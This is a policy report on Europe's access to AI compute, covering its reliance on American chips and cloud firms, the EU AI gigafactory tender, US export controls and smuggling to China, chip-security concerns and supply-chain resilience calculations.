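Trade figures also show Europe falling behind. Between January 2022 and July 2025, monthly American imports of servers, graphics processors and related parts roughly quadrupled, while the EU's rose by about 70%, according to the Federal Reserve. The customs categories include ordinary servers, so they are only a loose guide to AI hardware. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of compute will rise to 8% by 2028 as planned data centres open, then fall back below 5% by 2031 because other regions are building faster.

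### Europe's reliance on American suppliers

American companies accounted for 96% of AI chip sales in the EU in 2024, according to the European Commission. This figure may leave out chips that Google designs and mostly rents out through its own cloud. Including them would make the American share even larger. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute worldwide, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

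American companies also own most of the data centres that house these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In Europe, the large American cloud companies control 35% of computing capacity, nearly half of planned capacity and 70% of the cloud market, according to Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade*. The European figures cover all computing, so the American share of AI compute there may be higher. A French start-up could easily depend on American companies for its chips, data centre and AI model.

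### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's main response so far has been to put American chips in European data centres. EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing venture of the EU and participating countries, oversees 19 "AI factories" and 13 smaller partner sites, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). AI factories are centres linked to public supercomputers, where researchers and companies can get computing time and small firms get free support. JUPITER, the German supercomputer behind one of them, runs on Nvidia chips and was among the world's ten most powerful systems in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A French machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027 and will use chips from AMD, another American company.

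On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories", which private companies would build and run. The tender covers two sizes of site. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium sites with at least 75,000 AI processors each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. According to Agence Europe, the medium sites can start with 25,000, as many as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, gave the 100,000 minimum for all seven sites and reported that together they would more than double the EU's AI compute.

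The table uses the training formula to give a sense of scale, assuming chips as fast as the H100, 40% utilisation and a 90-day run that uses the whole site.

| Site | AI processors | Training compute | Multiple of the AI Act threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful AI factory | 25,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 8 |
| Medium gigafactory | 75,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 23 |
| Large gigafactory | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 31 |

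The gigafactories will have newer chips. If these were five times as fast as the H100, a large site could do about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, three times the total used to train Grok 4. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about 6 × 10^28 operations by mid-2028, 40 times what the gigafactory could do. If they grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would still be five times as large as the gigafactory's run. A gigafactory also has to serve many customers, so few would get the whole site for three months. The sites could train very capable models and run many agents, but they are unlikely to match the largest American training runs.

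### Who pays for the gigafactories

The headline cost of the AI gigafactories is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Much of the public money is uncertain. Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. EuroHPC JU says most of the public funds will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and is still under negotiation.

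Governments will use the public money to buy computing time, and their promise to be early customers gives investors some assurance that the site will have income. The EU would pay up to €100 million for each medium site in the first phase and up to €400 million more in the second, Agence Europe reports. That is a small part of the cost, since the Commission estimates that each gigafactory needs at least €4 to 5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). This estimate looks low for the large sites, where it works out at €40,000 to €50,000 per processor. That amount has to cover the building, power supply and network as well as the chip, which can cost tens of thousands of euros.

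The gigafactory programme would cost about $34 billion over several years, at the exchange rate used by DW (2026). American companies are spending much more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Its rival Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in that quarter, more than the 600,000 processors the seven gigafactory sites would have between them if all met their minimum size.

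### Progress by late 2026

An informal round in 2025 drew 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building AI gigafactories, worth more than €230 billion, according to Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said not all of them would materialise. Eighteen member states have joined the procurement, european.cloud (2026) reported.

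The first deadline for formal bids was 12 November 2026. A week before it, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Companies that had already bid had to resubmit for technical reasons.

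EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. The medium sites will probably miss it, because the 18 months begin only after EuroHPC JU has evaluated bids and signed contracts, which it has to do after February.

The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help the planned gigafactories get chips. But its plan for the gigafactories also aims at "strategic autonomy in the design and production of AI semiconductors", on the reasoning that large European data centres will create demand for European chips. That demand could matter when the first processors wear out or become obsolete, perhaps in the early 2030s, but no European company is ready to supply the sites in 2028.

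### Whether AI capability requires domestic chips

AI capability requires compute, and compute requires advanced chips. The case for domestic production also assumes that a region cannot count on having these chips unless it can make them, which is doubtful.

Most AI chips are made outside the countries that lead in AI. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but its companies rely mainly on fabs in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has no AI developer to rival the leading American or Chinese ones.

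China's experience also suggests that access to chips matters more than producing them. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data. The others used Nvidia chips that developers had imported, stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese developers have nevertheless come close to the American leaders. In October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for cybersecurity tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

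China's experience also shows that a domestic chip industry may do little to help a country that loses access to advanced chips. Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's chips provide some computing power, but they have not replaced Nvidia's despite a decade of heavy state support for chipmaking.

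### Buying and renting compute

So far, Europe has mostly been free to buy chips or rent computing time abroad. Its small share of compute is due more to low investment than to any American refusal to sell. For a company that needs compute for three months, renting may be cheaper than building its own capacity.

The United States can withdraw European access to advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export limits that put Poland and some other EU members in a second tier of countries with limited access. Poland never got a clear explanation, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* (2026). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. European leaders still worry that any part of US policy could change in a deal with China, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), a paper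 from the Brussels think tank CERRE. CERRE also writes that the Trump administration sees allies mainly as "export destinations". That view gives Washington a commercial reason to keep selling to them.

The US government can also restrict models directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A European chip fab would not have restored access to them. Bruegel's podcast *The battle for the AI stack* (2026) discusses the turmoil around these models and describes Europe as exposed because it depends on the United States for both chips and models.

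The damage from a cut-off depends on what Europe owns. A provider can end a rental or block a model within a day, but chips that a European company has bought and installed would keep working. An export ban would therefore mainly stop Europe's computing capacity from growing, and Europe would soon fall behind. If Europe had 5% of the world's compute and could add nothing for two years while compute elsewhere grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, its share would fall below 1%.

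American-owned data centres in Europe are an intermediate case. The hardware is under European jurisdiction, and jurisdiction mattered more than ownership when China blocked Nexperia's exports from Dongguan. But the owner could probably disable the software from abroad. Europe 2031 argues that hosting a large share of the world's compute would discourage other countries from restricting access. This may be true of its example, a continent with half of the world's compute, but a 5% share offers much less protection.

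Buying chips for European-run data centres therefore deals with the most sudden risk, and it can begin years before a new fab could open. It does not protect Europe from a long ban or a war over Taiwan.

### More efficient algorithms

Europe may also need less compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A hospital or manufacturer that needs only last year's capabilities could soon get them from a few chips, and open-weight models would spare it the cost of training its own model.

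More efficient methods do not close the gap between Europe and countries that have more chips. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a task by a factor of ten, a country with 15 times Europe's compute can still perform the task 15 times as often. Its researchers can also run more experiments to find the next improvement.

How far efficient algorithms can make up for limited access to chips depends on what Europe wants. They make it easier to use good AI widely, even with a modest stock of chips. They do much less for a European developer trying to overtake OpenAI. Europe would also depend on others to keep releasing open-weight models, and the best of these now come from China.

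### What a European fab would add

A fab in Europe would secure only one step of the supply chain. It would still need American designs and imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States could withhold designs or design software just as it could withhold finished chips. A failure at any essential step stops the whole supply. If there were five such steps, each with an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failing would be about 10%. Making one step perfectly safe would lower that only to about 8%.

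A leading-edge European fab would also have to win most of its orders from customers other than the gigafactories. If 70% of the sixty or so H100-sized chips on each wafer work, the 600,000 processors for all seven sites would take about 14,000 wafers. Intel's Leixlip plant, at 35,000 wafers a month, could process that many in under two weeks. Newer AI processors often combine two large chips, but the order would still take less than a month.

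The fab's supporters can reply that a war over Taiwan could stop most AI chip production at once, so a second source in Europe might be worth much more than the simple calculation suggests. Under the Chips Act 2.0 proposal, a leading-edge plant would run pilot production between 2030 and 2033. It could replace lost AI chips only if Nvidia or another designer adapted its designs to the plant's process before a crisis began, and if HBM kept arriving from South Korea, which is close to where the fighting would be. Nvidia would have little reason to adapt its designs unless the plant could also compete for its ordinary orders.

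## Security concerns about advanced chips

Policy papers on "chip security" often combine three different concerns: a rival could gain military or cyber capability from advanced chips, a country's own armed forces could be unable to get the chips they need, or someone could have tampered with a chip or be able to control it remotely. These concerns need different remedies. Export controls limit what a rival can buy but don't supply European armed forces, and a European fab would not stop anyone from smuggling AI chips into China.

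### Why the United States restricted AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and made clear that it would normally refuse them. The same rule covered machines for making advanced chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains why its licence requirement for advanced chips covers every buyer in China. According to the document, China's armed forces use supercomputers and AI to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up decisions and jam radar, and the state uses AI to watch its citizens. All of these uses require advanced chips. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also moves civilian technology into the armed forces, so a seller often cannot tell where a chip will end up.

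The evidence was strongest for weapons design. In 2015 the United States had already blacklisted four Chinese organisations over supercomputers that it believed served nuclear weapons work. The argument about AI was more of a forecast. There is some outside support for the claim that civilian and military buyers are hard to separate. The American think tank IAPS concludes in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips once they are in China. If that is right, a policy of selling only to civilian customers would not work.

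The controls also cover the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on American software or machinery. It claims similar authority over ASML's machines.

### How the limits work

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

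The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at or above a set speed, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes a second. The rule applied only to chips that met both limits, so Nvidia slowed the links on its H800 and kept the processing power. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test. It also added a lower limit, starting at a TPP of 1,600, for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, so that buyers could not assemble the same power from many small chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to firms with Chinese parent companies.

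Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which often matters more when a model is answering users. The limits had targeted training and left much of the work of answering users unrestricted. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains.

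| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Designed for the 2022 limits, restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Designed for the 2023 limits, stopped in April 2025, licences promised again three months later |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026, shipments ended by November |

Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links the reversals over export limits on Nvidia's H20 chip to bargaining over tariffs. Those reversals make it hard to see the limits as purely a technical judgement about danger.

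### Sales to China in 2026

The biggest reversal came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, falls under these limits. So does AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is just under 21,000, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit products already on sale.

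Sellers can ship to China no more than half as many units of a chip as they ship to American customers, and they cannot delay American orders to do so. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sending the chips through the United States also allowed Washington to collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that sales under these controls would ["strengthen the American technology ecosystem"](Bureau of Industry and Security).

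Few H200 chips reached China at first. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold none there. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

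Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. IAPS had estimated that selling the maximum of 890,000 chips would add over 250% to the processing power China could otherwise expect in 2026. On the same basis, 80,000 chips would add a little over 20%, which is useful to Chinese developers but far from what either side of the debate had predicted.

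### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia or Germany. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed this gap among the parts of the chip industry still open to China.

The United States moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 760 H100s. That many chips running for a year at 40% utilisation would do just under 10^25 operations,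 the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if the exporter files reports. No EU country is on the list, but the commerce secretary can add more countries.

European data centres that already provide more computing than the limit to Chinese-owned customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. As worded, the rule could even cover computing for Volvo Cars, which is based in Sweden but belongs to the Chinese group Geely. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the bureau has required licences for direct sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad since 2023 and repeated this in May 2026.

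### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a third country and send them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers sent between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

Court cases reveal only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

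Officials suspect that some much larger purchases also reached China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly made deals for $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The suspicion remains unconfirmed, and renting chips to Chinese customers from a site outside China was often legal before November.

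### What the controls have achieved

Export controls have reduced China's supply of computing power, and Huawei makes far too few chips to replace what was lost. Even some of Huawei's earlier chips appear to have been made by TSMC, which stopped supplying a Chinese customer in 2024 after investigators found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei processor.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That market is so short of chips that half of it can still be a small amount of compute.

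The effect of export controls on Chinese models is less obvious, since the best of them remain close to the leading American models. A small share of chips getting past the controls may be enough to keep the gap narrow. A developer can train a strong model with tens of thousands of chips but needs far more to offer it to hundreds of millions of people. Controls that block most but not all chips should therefore limit the use of AI in China more than the quality of its best models. The gap might also have closed completely without the controls, but no one can know whether it would have.

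Another possible reason is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in early 2025, but DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

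If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 50 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run. Distillation can teach a model valuable skills cheaply, but at that scale it cannot replace the rest of the training, which still needs chips. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, because the stronger model runs on chips that stay in the United States.

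### The case against the controls

Critics say the controls cost American companies sales, push China towards self-sufficiency and harm allies.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, expects demand from other customers to make up for it. She is probably right while AI chips are scarce. The Institute for Progress, which opposes the H200 sales, points out that chips for China use wafers, memory and packaging that could go into chips for American customers. European buyers compete for this capacity too, so the controls may slightly improve their supply. The lost sales will matter more if production catches up with demand.

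The argument about self-sufficiency is stronger. CSIS reports that Beijing has encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". But China was subsidising its chip industry heavily long before 2022, and it turned away most H200s when they were available. This refusal suggests that selling more chips would not have ended China's drive for self-sufficiency. It also suggests that the controls damaged China's trust in American supply in a way that later licences could not repair.

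European companies bear some of the compliance costs. When the bureau asked for comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent warned that smaller firms would turn down lawful business because they could not understand the rules. The bureau disagreed that the rules were so hard to follow, but it simplified the chip test. The AI Diffusion Rule harmed allies much more directly.

### When Washington limited chips for EU countries

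In its last days in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were among the close allies that faced few restrictions. The other 17, including Austria, Czechia, Poland and Portugal, were in a middle group that could import only a limited number of advanced AI chips. China and other embargoed countries remained largely barred from importing them.

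Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A government could double its allocation by agreeing to protect the chips in line with American security interests. Even doubled, Poland's allocation would have been just enough for one of the large AI gigafactories the EU now plans if the gigafactory used chips as fast as the H100, and too small if it used newer ones.

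The limits' stated purpose was to keep advanced AI away from "malicious actors" while supplying countries that accepted American safeguards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But they treated some EU countries differently from others, even though goods normally move freely within the single market. A company could have needed an American licence to move its own chips from Germany to Poland. Large American cloud companies could apply for a status that let them build data centres in the middle group of countries without counting against the national limits, which would have given Polish customers another reason to rent from them.

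Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested. The administration did not formally withdraw the rule until the November 2026 rule, but the limits never reduced Europe's supply. They still showed that Washington was willing to ration chips to members of the EU and NATO.

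American policy has since moved towards selling allies more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies offer chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications as a package, and the government can support chosen packages with loans and guarantees. Sellers must still follow US export controls and rules on who may use the technology. A European buyer could get a working system quickly, but would depend on American suppliers at every level, and the US government could still change the rules.

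### Chips for Europe's armed forces

Unlike AI developers, armed forces buy few chips, keep them for decades and have little influence over manufacturers. Defence accounts for only one or two per cent of the world's chip sales.

An air force buying 500 aircraft, each with 20 copies of a chip one centimetre square, would need 10,000 chips. A modern wafer holds about 600 of them, so the programme would use around 20 wafers, allowing for some faulty chips. A large foundry starts tens of thousands of wafers a month, so it has little commercial reason to keep an old process running for such a small order.

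Weapons also stay in service longer than their chips stay in production. When the war in Ukraine revived demand for Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in 2022, the manufacturer, Raytheon, had to redesign part of the electronics because some components were no longer sold. Armed forces can buy a lifetime's stock before production ends, pay a small fab to keep making the part, or redesign the equipment. All three are expensive, but none requires a leading-edge fab. Most weapons run on ordinary chips. In 2022 the British defence institute RUSI found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, mostly American, in 27 Russian weapons and military systems.

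AI is the main exception. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to help officers find and choose targets. According to a 2024 Georgetown University study, about 20 people using Maven in an American army unit could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison relies on exercises, so the gain in a real war may be smaller, and faster targeting does not guarantee that the targets are correct. But an army without such a system could be much slower than one that has it.

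NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. European forces that use it need American software as well as American chips. The chips are probably easier to secure, because a defence ministry could buy them in peacetime and keep them, but it could not stockpile future software updates. The European Commission's gigafactory estimate implies a cost of up to €50,000 per processor, including the building and power supply. At that price, 2,000 processors would cost €100 million, about as much as one modern fighter jet.

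### Tampered and counterfeit chips

A hardware backdoor is a hidden circuit that gives an attacker access to a chip. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan demonstrated a working one in a processor they built. A tiny extra circuit stored a little electric charge each time a program ran an unusual sequence of instructions. Once it had enough charge, it gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests would almost never trigger it.

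Inspectors can sometimes find such changes. German researchers photographed four chips with an electron microscope in 2023 and compared the images with the original designs. They found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all in the most advanced chip, made at 28 nm. The method destroys the chip it examines, and it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the design.

There is much less evidence of real attacks. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to servers made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. An attacker can usually get the same access more easily through a software flaw, which may be why confirmed hardware backdoors are rare.

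Counterfeit chips are a proven problem. Dealers take used chips from scrapped electronics, sand off the markings and print new ones. A US Senate investigation in 2012 found about 1,800 cases in the American defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million suspected counterfeit parts, some of which had reached military aircraft. Even if such parts contain nothing malicious, they may fail early. The risk is greatest when the original manufacturer has stopped making a chip and the armed forces have to buy it from dealers, so a reliable supply of older chip models also protects against counterfeits.

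### Location checks and remote control

Some American lawmakers want AI chips to report their location, which would help expose smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require this for exported chips.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

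If a chip responds to a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shanghai. A slow response is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer near Frankfurt could respond in its place. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators check where their chips are. A smuggler could disconnect a chip from the internet, but the missing response would be a warning sign.

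A location check can work without a way to switch the chip off, but buyers may struggle to confirm that there isn't one. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. They published no proof, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Beijing had a commercial reason to discourage purchases. For European buyers, software is the more realistic means of remote control, since chips need regular updates from the manufacturer.

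The EU plans a cybersecurity risk assessment of chips. The closest precedent is its work on 5G mobile networks. Governments pooled their national assessments in 2019 and agreed on common measures in early 2020, including limits on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023, only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers. Chips will be harder to assess, because a mobile network has a few main suppliers that its operator knows, while a single car can contain more than a thousand chips that the carmaker never bought directly.

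## What supply-chain resilience means and what it costs

Supply-chain resilience is the ability to keep supplying chips through disruptions such as fires, misjudged orders, export bans and wars, and to recover quickly from them. A country can make more chips at home and still be fragile, although politicians often use "resilience" to mean domestic production. Japan made many of its own car microcontrollers in March 2021, but a fire at a Renesas plant that month still disrupted Japanese carmakers because so much of that production was on one site.

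Self-sufficiency means making everything one needs at home. Efficiency means getting chips at the lowest cost when nothing goes wrong, which usually favours a single supplier, fabs running at full capacity and small stocks. Security of supply means that chips keep arriving, which is the buyer's ultimate goal. Resilience is one way to achieve it, and preventing disruptions, for example by keeping the peace around Taiwan, is another.

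Full self-sufficiency would be expensive and might not make supply steadier. In its *Supply Chain Resilience Review*, the OECD (2025) estimates that policies to bring supply chains home could cut world trade by more than 18% and world GDP by more than 5%. Individual member countries could lose 3.2 to 13.1% of their GDP. GDP would also become less stable in over half of the economies studied, probably in part because shocks in domestic industries often do more damage than shocks abroad. These estimates are a good argument against self-sufficiency as a general aim. But they cover all goods, and nobody proposes to make every chip in Europe, so they are of little help in deciding whether to build another fab in Dresden.

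### Time to recover and time to survive

The supply-chain researcher David Simchi-Levi told MIT News that companies spent many years cutting costs through outsourcing and offshoring. He and his colleagues worked with Ford for three years to find out where this had left the carmaker exposed. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) uses two measures. Time to recover is how long a plant or supplier takes to return to full function after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the rest of the system can carry on without loss while that site is down. A company is exposed to losses wherever the time to recover is longer than the time to survive.

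If another plant can make up the missing volume by adding a shift, Supply Chain Digest counts the time that takes as the time to recover. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota set out to reduce its time to recover to two weeks throughout its supply chain. Chip fabs cannot come close to two weeks, because a leading-edge wafer commonly spends three months or more in production.

Working with the car-parts supplier Denso, Simchi-Levi found that a 10-day interruption at a wafer plant could take six to twelve months to recover from, according to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026). Limited spare capacity probably explains much of the delay. A plant that normally runs at 95% of capacity has only 5% to spare for catching up, so it would need about 190 days to make up 10 days of lost production.

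The Ford model simulates shutting down each supplier site in turn for as long as it would take to recover. It then calculates how many vehicles Ford would lose even with the best response, such as moving stock or idling a less profitable plant. This method doesn't require estimates of how likely a fire or flood is. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could shut down without reducing Ford's production, while 408 would cause very high losses. Some of the largest potential losses came from parts on which Ford spent little, similar to the 40-cent chips whose shortage stopped car plants a few years later.

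Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they can recover. The researchers therefore calculated survival times first, so that Ford could question the suppliers whose failure would hurt it within days. But Ford has up to ten tiers of suppliers and knew much less about those it did not buy from directly, which include most chip fabs.

### A 26-week outage

Suppose a manufacturer loses its main chip supplier for 26 weeks. It has eight weeks' stock, and a second source can cover 30% of its needs. It therefore uses up 0.7 weeks' worth of stock each week:

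time to survive = weeks of stock ÷ (1 − second source's share) = 8 ÷ 0.7 = 11.4 weeks

output lost = weeks of outage × (1 − second source's share) − weeks of stock = 26 × 0.7 − 8 = 10.2 weeks

The manufacturer runs normally for 11.4 weeks and at 30% for the other 14.6. The table shows the effect of doubling its stock, its second source or both, and includes a year-long outage for comparison.

| Arrangement | Time to survive | Output lost in 26 weeks | Output lost in 52 weeks |
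|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks' stock, 30% second source | 11.4 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 28.4 weeks |
| 16 weeks' stock, 30% second source | 22.9 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 20.4 weeks |
| 8 weeks' stock, 60% second source | 20 weeks | 2.4 weeks | 12.8 weeks |
| 16 weeks' stock, 60% second source | 40 weeks | None | 4.8 weeks |

Doubling the stock is about as good as doubling the second source for a half-year outage, and the two are equal at just under 27 weeks. The second source is much better for a year-long outage because it keeps delivering after the extra stock runs out.

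The example's assumption that the second source delivers at once is optimistic. If deliveries took 12 weeks to begin, the manufacturer in the first row would lose 13.8 weeks of output instead of 10.2. The failed supplier's other customers would also turn to the same second source. If they took half of the capacity the manufacturer was counting on, the manufacturer would lose 14.1 weeks.

### What each safeguard covers

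| Safeguard | Disruption it suits | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Short interruption of any kind | Money tied up in chips that may go out of date | Long outages |
| Second source | Failure of one supplier or site | Extra design work and testing | Both suppliers are in the same region, or the second is full |
| Interchangeable chips | Misjudged demand, shortage of one model | Redesign, and some wasted silicon | Shortage of all similar chips |
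| Long contract | A boom in which others would outbid the buyer | Paying for unwanted chips when demand falls | Fires, wars and export bans |
| Allied suppliers | Coercion by a rival state | Higher prices in some cases | The ally changes its policy or is caught in the same war |
| Domestic fab | Foreign export bans, blocked shipping | Billions up front, then higher running costs | Packaging or materials come from abroad |
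| Monitoring | Gives early warning of many kinds | Staff, and companies' confidential data | Nobody has spare chips to send |

Stockpiling chips is cheaper for carmakers than for AI companies. A company that makes a million cars a year, with $600 worth of chips in each, would need $92 million for eight more weeks' stock. If storage, interest and obsolescence cost 20% of that a year, the stock would add about $18 to the cost of each car. Eight weeks of lost output would be some 154,000 cars. At an assumed profit of $5,000 per car, the stock would pay for itself if an outage long enough to use it all happened more than about once in 40 years. A stockpile of 10,000 AI chips might tie up $300 million, and the next generation would soon make them outdated. Timing also matters, because companies that all build up stock during a shortage add to the bullwhip effect.

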